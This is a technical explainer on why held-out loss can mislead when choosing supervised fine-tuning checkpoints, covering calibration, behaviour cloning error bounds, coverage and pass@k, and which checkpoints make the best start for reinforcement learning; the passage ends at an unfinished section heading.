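Suppose two checkpoints from one run answer 100 two-option questions. The earlier checkpoint is unsure of every answer, while the later one is right more often but very confident when it is wrong.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it gets right | 70 | 80 |
| Probability of the correct option on those | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Questions it gets wrong | 30 | 20 |
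| Probability of the correct option on those | 0.3 | 0.005 |
| Loss | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Accuracy when it gives its preferred option | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy when it samples an option | 51% | 76% |

The later checkpoint's loss is

$$-(0.8\ln 0.95 + 0.2\ln 0.005) = 0.04 + 1.06 = 1.10$$

so its 20 mistakes account for 96% of the total. Being wrong with a probability of 0.005 on the correct option costs 5.3, more than four times as much as being wrong with a probability of 0.3. For accuracy, each counts as one mistake.

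Accuracy also improves when the model samples its answers, as the last row shows, so the effect doesn't come only from rounding each probability to right or wrong. Expected accuracy under sampling is the ordinary average of the probabilities on the correct options. The loss $L$ corresponds to their geometric mean, $e^{-L}$, which is 0.49 for the earlier checkpoint and 0.33 for the later one. A few values near zero sharply lower a geometric mean but hardly change an ordinary average.

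A low enough loss does still guarantee high accuracy. Wu and colleagues show that, for data that really follow a logistic model,

$$\text{excess error} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. If the loss is within 0.0002 of its minimum, the error rate is within two percentage points of its own minimum. If the loss is within 0.02, the guarantee weakens to 20 points. The inequality puts a ceiling on the error but no floor under it, so a model with a high loss may still be accurate. Because the entropy of SFT data is unknown, a developer can't tell whether a checkpoint is close enough to the minimum for a guarantee like this to be useful.

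### Why confidence keeps growing

Once a model gets its training examples right, it can lower the training loss further by becoming more confident. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analyzed what happens as this continues in logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Its loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is positive if the model is right and grows with its confidence.

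Soudry and colleagues studied separable data, meaning that some linear model classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up all of such a model's weights always lowers the training loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weights. They proved that the weights grow in proportion to $\log t$, where $t$ is the number of steps, and that the direction of the weights approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

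Scaling up the weights changes the loss but not the answers. If the weights become ten times as large, the loss on a validation example with $u=-1$, which the model gets wrong, rises from 1.3 to 10. On an example with $u=1$, which it gets right, the loss falls from 0.31 to almost zero. The loss on a right answer can't fall below zero, but the loss on a wrong answer can grow without limit. If the maximum-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows in proportion to $\log t$.

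Meanwhile, accuracy may improve because the direction of the weights is still changing. It approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly, with a gap that typically shrinks like $1/\log t$, so the margin can keep widening long after the training loss is close to zero. The researchers expect a wider margin to reduce errors on many datasets, but their proof doesn't guarantee it.

They also trained an image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for much longer than usual.

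| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

Validation loss more than doubled while the error rate fell by over a quarter. The error rate did not fall steadily, so a developer who compared only epochs 100 and 200 would have seen both measures get worse. Soudry and colleagues recommend using the validation error rate, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

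This was a single illustrative run, and the proof covers only linear models, or deep networks in which only one layer is changing. The optimiser also matters, since Adam, a close relative of the one most language-model developers use, did not reach the maximum-margin solution in a small test. The proof therefore doesn't predict where SFT would end up. But SFT minimises the same kind of loss, which also falls when a model becomes more confident about examples it already gets right.

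### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% should be correct. In the made-up example, the earlier checkpoint gives its preferred options an average probability of 63% and is right 70% of the time. The later checkpoint is right more often, 80% of the time, but it is overconfident because it gives its preferred options an average probability of 96%.

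Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in a 110-layer network trained to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 250, the loss on test images fell and then rose, and during that rise the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They interpret this as overfitting that damaged the network's probabilities rather than its choice of class. Larger networks and those with less weight decay tended to be worse calibrated, although the researchers don't claim to have found the cause.

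*Calibration of Neural Networks using Splines* (2020) points out that log-loss combines calibration error with classification error. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommend for improving calibration, can help to separate the two. It divides a model's logits, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, by a single number $T$, chosen to give the lowest loss on held-out data. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less confident but leaves its options in the same order, so accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses temperature scaling to remove differences in overall confidence before comparing models.

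In the made-up example, the best $T$ is about 5.6 for the earlier checkpoint and 4.5 for the later one. Rescaling lowers the earlier checkpoint's loss from 0.72 to 0.69 and the later one's from 1.10 to 0.62. The later checkpoint now has the lower loss as well as the higher accuracy.

A developer could apply the same test to SFT checkpoints by fitting $T$ on half of the validation set and measuring the loss on the other half. If the ordinary loss rises but the rescaled loss keeps falling, the model is mainly becoming overconfident. If both rise, overall confidence doesn't fully explain the increase, and the model may be getting worse at ranking possible next tokens.

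Text adds a complication that image labels don't have. Suppose that writers use two wordings of the same answer equally often, and that the model gives each a probability of 0.5. Its loss on that choice is 0.69. If more training leads it to favour one wording with a probability of 0.95, the loss rises to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 0.95 + \ln 0.05) = 1.52$$

even though every response is as good as before. A rise in validation loss after SFT may therefore reflect a narrower choice of words, with no extra mistakes at all.

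### Evidence from fine-tuned language models

The best-known example is InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 for 16 epochs on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Validation loss started to rise after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and human preference ratings. The team therefore chose its final SFT checkpoint by reward-model score on validation prompts. It used the same method to choose the best versions of its comparison models, which were GPT-3 fine-tuned on two collections of public language tasks.

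The human ratings matter because a reward model can give high scores to a style that people don't like, so a rising score alone would be weak evidence. Since both measures improved, the later checkpoints probably did give better answers. But Ouyang and colleagues give no scores for individual epochs when they explain their choice, so we can't tell how much quality they would have lost by stopping after the first.

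*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* reports that Zhou and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in LIMA, a language model fine-tuned on a small set of carefully chosen examples. Perplexity on held-out text rose during fine-tuning while the model's responses kept improving. They chose their checkpoints using a small development set instead of perplexity.

The agent study provides the most detailed figures. Besides the household simulator, the researchers used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to imitate a much larger one that could search Wikipedia up to four times before answering. They trained for three, five or seven epochs on 1,000 questions, with one to four demonstrations for each. They measured validation loss on the larger model's demonstrations for 818 other questions, and accuracy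 by having every checkpoint answer 3,000 further questions.

Validation curves were available for 11 of these runs. In 10 of them, the first-epoch checkpoint had the lowest validation loss, while the most accurate checkpoint always came from the third epoch or later. Choosing checkpoints by validation loss would have lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. The table gives accuracy for the four runs that lasted seven epochs.

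| Demonstrations per question | After epoch 1 | After epoch 3 | After epoch 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 48.0% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 52.1% | 53.9% |

The researchers' estimate of the lost accuracy is probably a little too high, because it relies on the best of several scores, each with a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Comparing the first and last checkpoints of each run avoids this problem, because neither is chosen for its score. In all 12 runs in the paper's results, the last checkpoint was more accurate than the first, by 1.6 to 6.6 points, which is very unlikely to be due to luck.

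Extra epochs could also raise measured accuracy just by making the model more confident, even if its preferred answers were no better. This is because the model sampled its responses at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. In the made-up example, accuracy rises by 10 points when each checkpoint gives its preferred option but by 25 when it samples. Sampling from the first checkpoint at a lower temperature might therefore produce some of the HotpotQA gain without more training. Testing the saved checkpoints at several temperatures would show whether it does.

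The first checkpoint may also be weak because it has had little training. An epoch was only 46 updates with one demonstration per question. Using four demonstrations per question made it about four times as long, and accuracy after the first epoch was 4.6 points higher. Validation loss may reach its minimum when the model has learned the general style of the demonstrations but is not yet good at searching and combining facts.

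The household simulator results are consistent with this. In all 15 runs, the most successful checkpoint came between the fifth and eighth of eight epochs. The results don't include a comparison with the checkpoints that validation loss would have chosen, so they show only that long SFT helped.

All three cases involve repeated passes over a fairly small SFT dataset. In pretraining, a model typically trains on most of its text only once, and held-out loss usually keeps falling, even during catastrophic overtraining.

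### When a rising loss does signal harm

A rising loss is more worrying when the training data contain many wrong answers. Wu and colleagues studied logistic regression with partly random labels and more features than examples. The training data are separable, as in Soudry and colleagues' work, but a model that fits every example must also fit the labels that are wrong by chance.

In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, the loss and the error rate on new data were both close to their best values at a well-chosen stopping point, and both got worse once the model had fitted all its training examples. Wu and colleagues also proved that, with training to convergence, the expected loss on new data grows without limit and the model remains poorly calibrated.

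They also proved a limit on accuracy for one class of problems, in which only a few features matter. Any model that fits all $n$ training examples has an excess error rate of at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$. Halving this bound requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand to a trillion. Early stopping can reach a small excess error with far fewer examples.

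Their analysis also suggests when the harm begins. One of their stopping rules ends training when the training loss falls to the true model's loss on the same data. A model can go below that level only by fitting noise in the training labels. The rule isn't practical because applying it requires knowing the true model.

These results don't contradict the evidence from InstructGPT or HotpotQA, because the noise in good SFT data is mostly in the wording. Memorising one writer's phrasing raises the loss but needn't make the answers worse. A developer whose demonstrations include many mistakes, such as unchecked responses from another model, has more reason to take a rising validation loss seriously, because the model may be memorising wrong answers. This conclusion is extrapolated from linear models, though, and would need testing on language models with known error rates in their SFT data.

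Overconfidence is also harmful if anyone relies on the model's probabilities. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that should hand over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose such a system refers every answer with a confidence below 90% to a doctor. With the earlier checkpoint in the made-up example, it would refer all 100 answers. With the later one, it would refer none, including the 20 wrong answers, which have a confidence of 99.5%. Temperature scaling would lower the confidence of all the answers, but the wrong ones would still have the highest, so the developer would need a different way to detect mistakes.

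Extreme confidence can also make a model's responses less varied, so pass@k at large $k$ may fall even as the first answer improves. This drop matters if reinforcement learning comes next.

Finally, the meaning of a higher loss depends on the text used to measure it. On held-out SFT responses, it may mean only that the model has become more confident or settled on one way of wording its answers. Springer and colleagues measured forgetting by the increase in loss on general web text, and a developer who sees such an increase should check whether the model has lost knowledge or skills that the SFT data don't cover.

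## What does an average loss hide about whole responses?

An average loss doesn't show how a model's mistakes are spread across its responses, or what happens when the model continues from its own mistake. Two checkpoints with the same loss can therefore differ in how many of their responses are entirely correct. They can also differ in how many attempts they need to produce a correct response, which matters if the next stage samples many responses and scores them.

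### Errors that build up

Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of tokens and writes responses of 200 tokens, so the average response contains two mistakes. If the mistakes fall at random, $0.99^{200}$ of the responses, or 13%, contain none. If they all fall in 1% of the responses, the other 99% contain none. If every response contains exactly two, no response is without mistakes. The average is the same in all three cases. If mistakes fall at random, the model would need an error rate of about 0.05% per token to keep 90% of responses free of them.

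This calculation assumes that one mistake doesn't make the next more likely. In practice it often does, because a mistake can lead the model into situations that its training data never covered. Researchers in imitation learning, who train machines to copy demonstrations, studied this problem in robots and self-driving cars before it came up in language models. Their simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model (a "policy") to predict the demonstrator's next action. SFT is behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

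The classic bound comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, restate it. Let $H$ be the number of steps in an attempt, $R$ the largest possible total reward, and $\varepsilon$ the average chance per step that the clone picks a different action from the demonstrator, measured on the demonstrator's own states. Then, up to a constant factor,

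$$\text{demonstrator's reward} - \text{clone's reward} \;\le\; R H \varepsilon$$

With an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, the chance of leaving the demonstrator's path at some point in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. Leaving it can lose the whole reward $R$, so the expected loss is at most $H\varepsilon R$. If each step is worth up to one point, then $R = H$ and the bound is $H^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.1%, that is 10 points out of 100 for a 100-step task, but all 1,000 points for a 1,000-step task. Ross and Bagnell showed that the loss can be this large even in a task with only three states.

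In many tasks, however, the clone can recover from a mistake. If a single wrong action lowers the score by only a point or two once the demonstrator takes over again, having the demonstrator label the states the clone actually reaches with the right action means far fewer demonstrations are needed on long tasks. A language model can sometimes recover too, for example by noticing and correcting an arithmetic slip, but a wrong assumption in the first line of a proof may invalidate everything after it.

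Foster and colleagues argue that the classic analysis is too pessimistic about cloning with logarithmic loss (cross-entropy). The table compares the guarantees for a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training could choose from.

| Total reward | Classic guarantee | Guarantee with log-loss |
|---|---|---|
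| At most $R$ | $RH\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $R\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
| Up to one point per step | $H^2\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |

One factor of $H$ disappears because the log-loss of a demonstration is the sum over its steps, so small errors at every step add up to a large loss over a long demonstration. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between clone and demonstrator did not widen as tasks got longer. The results for text were similar but less clear.

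The guarantee requires that one of the available policies match the demonstrator exactly (realisability) and that the policy use the same weights at every step, as language models do. Varied demonstrations, such as SFT data, bring back the $H^2$ in the second row unless mistakes are recoverable. When a response gets one score at the end, the total reward doesn't grow with length, so the more favourable first row applies.

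The theorem doesn't justify ranking checkpoints by average loss per token. It concerns the policy that best fits the training data and how many demonstrations learning requires. It doesn't compare two imperfect policies with similar average losses.

### Robots that copy demonstrations

Robotics has the most direct tests of how well held-out loss predicts success over a whole attempt. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained policies to lift a cube, hang up a tool and do other tasks with a simulated arm. They tested checkpoints from throughout training on 50 attempts each. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and the final checkpoint each had a success rate 10% to 100% lower than the best checkpoint in the run.

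The lower end of that range could be luck. Some of their runs tested 40 checkpoints. If all 40 had a true success rate of 80%, the best score among them would average about 91%, and the other checkpoints would look about 12% worse on average. But luck can't explain drops of 50% or 100%.

*Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) compared several proxy signals for choosing training settings, using more than 10,000 agents in nine simulated environments. One signal was the error of the agent's actions on held-out demonstrations. Another was the distance between the states the agent visited when it acted and those the demonstrator visited. Neither signal uses the task's reward. Choosing settings by the states visited worked best for all three learning algorithms, and the chosen agents came close to the demonstrator's performance. Action error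 worked less well but was still useful.

Agents trained by behaviour cloning also tended to have lower action error, even where another algorithm performed better, probably because behaviour cloning minimises that error. Next-token perplexity had the same weakness in Zeng and colleagues' comparison of training objectives.

In the newest test, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of putting a ball in a basket, then ran 930 attempts on a real robot with 82 checkpoints. Within each kind, checkpoints with lower held-out action error tended to succeed more often, but the number of demonstrations tracked success at least as closely. Only the two policies below, both trained on 200 demonstrations, have directly comparable errors.

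| | SmolVLA | $\pi_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out action error | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Success in all attempts | 38% | 73% |
| Success once the arm had moved | 71% | 73% |

Almost all of the difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never left its rest position. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. Predicting stillness can even improve the held-out score, since many demonstrations begin with a moment of stillness. For another policy, cutting that moment from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while its validation scores got slightly worse.

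Cowling's results come from one task in one laboratory, where the light was dimmer than in the demonstrations. He ran only final checkpoints on the robot, most of them about ten times, so his results can't show how well the loss ranks checkpoints within a run. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026), a separate study of a robot hand, found almost no correlation (0.08) between the best validation loss and how often the robot inserted an object it had picked up.

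Reference responses, like robot demonstrations, don't show how to recover from mistakes that experts don't make. A good writer never gets stuck repeating a sentence, so held-out text has no examples of how to stop. Robots still differ from language models in important ways, because their actions are continuous, their training losses are often not log-losses, and a collision can turn a tiny error into a failure.

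### Neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently

Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found that success can vary widely between checkpoints one training step apart. They made the imitation task as easy as they could, with 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated two-legged walker, a demonstrator that always acted the same way, and a clone with enough capacity to copy it. The validation loss fell smoothly, but the reward over 1,000 steps of walking jumped up and down throughout training.

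To see why, they took a checkpoint that walked well and moved its weights slightly in two directions that training might have taken. The validation loss changed almost in a straight line, while the reward changed erratically. Random batches of training data cause small movements like these at every step. Each movement hardly affects a single prediction, but each action's result feeds into the next, which can amplify the effect until the walker falls over. Unlimited fresh data, different network sizes and standard regularisation did not remove the swings in reward.

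Their simplest model has one weight, at a distance $d$ from the demonstrator's value. The loss is $d^2/2$. The reward is $-d^2$ up to a threshold and a large penalty beyond it. With a threshold of 0.1 and a penalty of 100, moving from $d = 0.09$ to $d = 0.11$ raises the loss from 0.004 to 0.006 and lowers the reward from −0.008 to −100.

Averaging helps because it cancels much of the random movement. Block and colleagues kept a running average of the weights, updated at every step by

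$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\bar\theta + \gamma\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the current weights and $\gamma$ is small. The averaged policies were much steadier in every setting they tried, and never did worse. Much larger batches and a rapidly falling learning rate also helped, but slowed training down.

They found something similar in a language model with 270 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They gave it one opening, about a boy and his dog, and had it always choose its most likely next word. Over 23 consecutive training steps, it produced four different continuations. The boy and dog fought over a ball in some and shared it in others.

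This shows that the text is unstable, but not that its quality is. The researchers measured only how much the stories differed, and a story about sharing is no better than one about a fight. The same instability could matter more on a maths problem, where one early word can commit the model to the wrong method. A developer who tests a single checkpoint would be wise to test neighbouring checkpoints too, or average their weights, before treating a small difference as real.

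### The coverage profile

If the next stage samples many responses and keeps or reinforces the good ones, the starting checkpoint only has to give good responses enough probability for sampling to find them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works out what this requires and how it relates to cross-entropy.

As before, let $p$ be the distribution of responses in the data and $q$ the model's distribution, but now for whole responses instead of tokens. The coverage profile is

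$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim p}\!\left[\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of responses in the data to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of their true probability. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If people write a certain response one time in ten and the model writes it one time in a thousand, the ratio is 100, so the response counts as missed at $N = 50$ but not at $N = 200$.

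The KL divergence, the part of the cross-entropy loss that a model can reduce, is the mean of $X = \ln(p/q)$. $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is the probability that $X$ is at least $\ln N$, so it describes the upper tail. Two checkpoints can have similar means and very different tails. In the made-up example below, every prompt has exactly one right response.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right response | 0.2 on every prompt | 0.9 on 80% of prompts, 0.001 on the rest |
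| KL divergence | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ | 0% | 20% |
| Right on a single try (pass@1) | 20% | 72% |
| Right at least once in 16 tries (pass@16) | 97% | 80% |

B has the lower loss and is much better on a single try. But on a fifth of the prompts it almost never produces the right answer, so A is the better choice for anyone who can draw 16 samples and recognise a correct one.

That procedure, best-of-$N$ sampling, draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Chen and colleagues proved that it works if and only if the model covers the task's good responses well, in the sense that the procedure's shortfall from a reference policy is roughly $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ measured against that policy. Even if only 10% of the responses in the data are right, covering the data at $N/10$ with a failure rate of 1% is enough to keep the shortfall to about 10%.

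### Good coverage despite a huge divergence

In an extreme case, the mean can be infinite even when the tail is small. Suppose one response has a probability of 0.001 and another has the remaining 0.999. A developer fits the two probabilities to 500 examples by maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. The rare response has a 61% chance of never appearing in those examples, in which case the fitted model gives it a probability of zero. Since $\ln(p/0)$ is infinite, so is the KL divergence. But the model misses only the rare response, so $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is 0.001 however large $N$ is.

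With 20,000 examples, the rare response will appear about 20 times, and there is a 99% chance that its fitted probability is more than half the true one. When it is, even $\mathrm{Cov}_2$ is zero. Either way coverage is good, although the average KL divergence over all possible samples is infinite for any finite number of examples. A real language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero, but a few extremely low probabilities can also inflate its KL divergence.

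A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. For $N$ greater than $e$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\ln(N/e)}$$

The guarantee is weak in practice. For checkpoint B, it shows only that $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ is at most 83%, while the true value is 20%. Lowering the bound to 10% would require an $N$ of about six million.

The bound is weaker still for longer responses. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum over its tokens, so a divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over a 200-token response and 20 over a 2,000-token one. The number of samples in the bound grows exponentially with that total. Chen and colleagues also proved that the divergence's growth with length can be unavoidable. Even with a single adjustable parameter, a model trained on $n$ examples of certain data has at least a 25% chance of a divergence above $H/4n$, where $H$ is the response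 length.

Their main theorem shows that coverage need not get worse that fast, so repeated sampling may still work for long answers. For the model that fits the training data best, the theorem gives an upper bound on $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ with two terms. The first is the usual statistical error from fitting a flexible model to limited data, divided by $\ln N$, so it shrinks as the sampling budget grows. The second is the error from responses too rare to learn from the sample, like the one-in-1,000 response. Neither term depends directly on response length or on how extreme the worst ratio is.

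The proof uses the fact that each training example the model misses at level $N$ has a logarithmic loss at least $\ln N$ higher under the model than under the true distribution. If a model misses 50 out of 1,000 examples at $N = 100$, its total loss on those 50 is at least $50 \times 4.6 = 230$ higher. It could offset this only by fitting the other 950 better than the true distribution does, and the statistical argument limits how much better it can fit them. So a model with poor coverage is unlikely to have the lowest training loss.

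In one experiment, small transformers learned to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 layers between start and finish. The KL divergence at the end of training grew in proportion to the number of layers, while coverage stayed about the same. Both results came from the 5% of problems that followed a rule too hard to learn and offered two routes at half the layers. If a model guesses at each choice, these problems add 0.14 to the divergence at 8 layers and 0.42 at 24. They add the same amount to $\mathrm{Cov}_{16}$ at every length because they are always 5% of the data.

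Coverage also depends on how developers train the model. The theorem applies to the best possible fit, and Chen and colleagues showed that coverage can get worse with length under ordinary stochastic gradient descent with one pass through the data. Limiting the size of each update removes the problem in the simple models they analysed. They suspect that the Adam optimiser has a similar benefit but didn't prove it.

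### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

A second graph experiment more closely resembles a developer's choice of checkpoint. Each prompt listed the connections in a graph, with a start and a finish. Four paths worked, and a rule about odd and even numbers determined which one the training data used. In 10% of the problems, the rule was reversed. The graph contained a clue to which version applied, but the clue was too complicated for the model to learn. The researchers pretrained the model on an equal mixture of problem types, then fine-tuned it on the 90:10 mixture, with fresh examples in every batch.

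The KL divergence improved throughout fine-tuning. Coverage improved until partway through, then got worse as the model stopped following the less common rule.

Both can happen in a simplified version. Suppose that at the halfway point the model gives each rule's path a probability of 0.5, because it can't predict which rule applies. By the end it has learned the proportions and gives the two paths probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

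| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ | 0% | 10% |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@8 | 99.6% | 95.7% |

The later model hasn't overfitted. For a model that can't tell the two kinds of problem apart, 0.9 and 0.1 are the best possible predictions, and more data would not change them. So held-out loss would give no warning, unlike in the SFT runs where validation loss rises.

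In the experiment, divergence and coverage predicted success about equally well when the model had only a few tries, but coverage was the better predictor when it had many. The researchers designed the task to produce this conflict, so the experiment doesn't show how often it arises in real SFT. But many SFT datasets mix common and rare kinds of request, and the prompt may not make clear which kind of answer the writer had in mind.

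### A tournament between checkpoints

A developer can't calculate coverage directly, because the formula contains the unknown $p$. Chen and colleagues instead compare each checkpoint with every other one, counting the held-out responses to which the other checkpoint gives at least $N$ times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count in any of these comparisons, and they select the checkpoint with the lowest score.

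For checkpoints A and B from the earlier table, with $N = 16$, B gives a right response at most 4.5 times the probability that A does, so A's score is 0%. On the 20% of prompts where B does badly, A gives the right response 200 times the probability that B does, so B's score is 20%. A wins the tournament, although B has the lower loss. On the 90:10 graph task, the tournament selected checkpoints with better pass@$N$ than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

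The method takes little extra compute because it uses only the probabilities that a developer already computes to measure held-out loss, with no need to generate responses. Its guarantee is somewhat loose. With $N = 100$, for example, one version limits the winner's $\mathrm{Cov}_{1000}$ to roughly the best candidate's $\mathrm{Cov}_{10}$ plus 0.1, plus a term that shrinks as the held-out set grows. A more complicated version removes the 0.1 but requires samples from each checkpoint and stronger assumptions about the candidates.

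Long responses could be a bigger obstacle. If two checkpoints differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token on a 1,000-token response, one gives the whole response $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much probability as the other. The difference might come entirely from a preference for certain phrases. At any realistic $N$, the tournament would then compare style more than the ability to find a right answer. Chen and colleagues note that for reasoning tasks it is enough to cover the final answer, however the model gets there. But computing the probability of a final answer requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways of reaching it, which in practice means sampling. Their tests used short paths through graphs, so the tournament still needs a trial on real SFT checkpoints.

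### Better first answers but fewer solved problems

Coverage also explains how SFT can improve a model's first answer while making it solve fewer problems over many attempts. For a given prompt, let $s$ be the chance that one sample is right. Pass@1 is the average of $s$ over all prompts, and pass@$k$ is the average of

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

which rises steeply when $s$ is small and then flattens out. Suppose that more SFT raises $s$ from 0.6 to 0.8 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.1 to 0.01 on another. Pass@1 rises from 35% to 40.5%. Pass@16 was already almost 100% on the first prompt, so it can't gain anything there, and on the second it drops from 81% to 15%. The average falls from 91% to 57%.

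Cobbe and colleagues reported this pattern in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), the paper that introduced GSM8K. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on its school maths problems for many epochs. Single-answer accuracy kept improving after the test loss started to rise, but the chance of at least one right answer in 100 samples fell. Their method had one model write 100 solutions and a second model pick the best, so they trained the first model for only two epochs.

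More recent work has looked for a remedy. Chen and colleagues cite *Rethinking Fine-Tuning When Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), by a different group, which found that pass@$N$ can get worse as training lowers the cross-entropy, and proposed a loss that limits the model's confidence. A loss that targets pass@$k$ directly shows the idea:

$$-\ln\!\left(1-(1-s)^k\right)$$

where $s$ is now the probability of the reference answer. With $k = 16$ and $s = 0.001$, this loss pushes the probability up almost as hard as cross-entropy does. At $s = 0.2$ it pushes only 12% as hard, because 16 tries will nearly always find the answer already. Cross-entropy keeps pushing towards a probability of 1, and some of that extra confidence can come at the expense of other prompts.

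Which checkpoint is better therefore depends on $k$. A developer who looks only at loss or single-answer accuracy would miss the decline. A score such as pass@64 may not predict how well a checkpoint will do after reinforcement learning, since that stage changes the model instead of just picking among its answers.

### Where the theory may not apply

The main theorem assumes realisability, meaning that some setting of the model's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly. Under this assumption, training produces good coverage. Training made coverage worse in the 90:10 graph task, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model could not learn to tell the two rules apart and so the assumption failed in practice. Real language models probably don't satisfy it exactly either. Without realisability, the general guarantee weakens as the KL divergence between the data distribution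 and the best available model grows, and that divergence may be large. The simpler version of the tournament doesn't need realisability.

The theory also uses best-of-$N$ sampling as a stand-in for reinforcement learning. The two are similar in that GRPO can't learn from a prompt when every sampled response fails. But reinforcement learning can raise a response's probability gradually, and practice on easy prompts may help with harder ones, so a response that is too rare to sample at the start may become common enough later. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that current methods can fail without coverage, but they say the minimum that reinforcement learning needs is unknown. They also assume that the prompts are the same in both stages.

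Finally, high coverage means that good responses are available, but bad ones can still be common. Checkpoint A covers every right answer and still gives a wrong one 80% of the time. That is acceptable if the next stage can reliably check answers. If the model is going straight to users, who normally see one response and may be unable to check it, B is the better choice.

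## Which SFT checkpoint is the best start for reinforcement learning?

The best start is often a checkpoint from partway through SFT, and the one with the highest benchmark score can be among the worst. Among checkpoints trained on the same kind of data, held-out loss has predicted results after reinforcement learning better than accuracy has, even though accuracy better describes the model's current answers. Most of the evidence comes from models with 30 billion parameters or fewer working on maths, code or puzzles, where a program can check the answer.

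### Accuracy, loss and pass@64 as forecasts

Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B different amounts of SFT on worked maths solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then trained every resulting checkpoint with GRPO on maths problems. A single run took up to five days, and the whole project used more than a million GPU hours. They repeated the reinforcement learning at least four times for each SFT recipe and kept the best result, measured by average accuracy across seven maths benchmarks.

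The table gives the rank correlation between the accuracy predicted from each proxy signal and the actual accuracy after reinforcement learning. Lower loss predicted a better result.

| Proxy signal after SFT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (pass@1) | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Average of the loss and pass@64 predictions | 0.97 | 0.90 |

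Accuracy after SFT was a fair guide to the best starting checkpoint, but the other signals were better. Mistral's accuracy rose over four epochs of SFT, but training for more than two did not improve its accuracy after reinforcement learning. Validation loss rose as SFT continued.

InstructGPT's validation loss also rose while its answers improved. Its developers were right to ignore the rise because they were judging the model by its answers, but a developer about to start reinforcement learning should treat the same rise as a warning.

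Although Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models, these correlations rest on only 16 Llama checkpoints and 10 Mistral ones. With 10 checkpoints, a measured correlation can easily be off by 0.2, so the Mistral figures alone don't show that loss is a better predictor than accuracy. Loss may also predict well partly because the amount of data differed, since more examples would tend to both lower the loss and improve the final model.

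### Why a rising loss matters more before reinforcement learning

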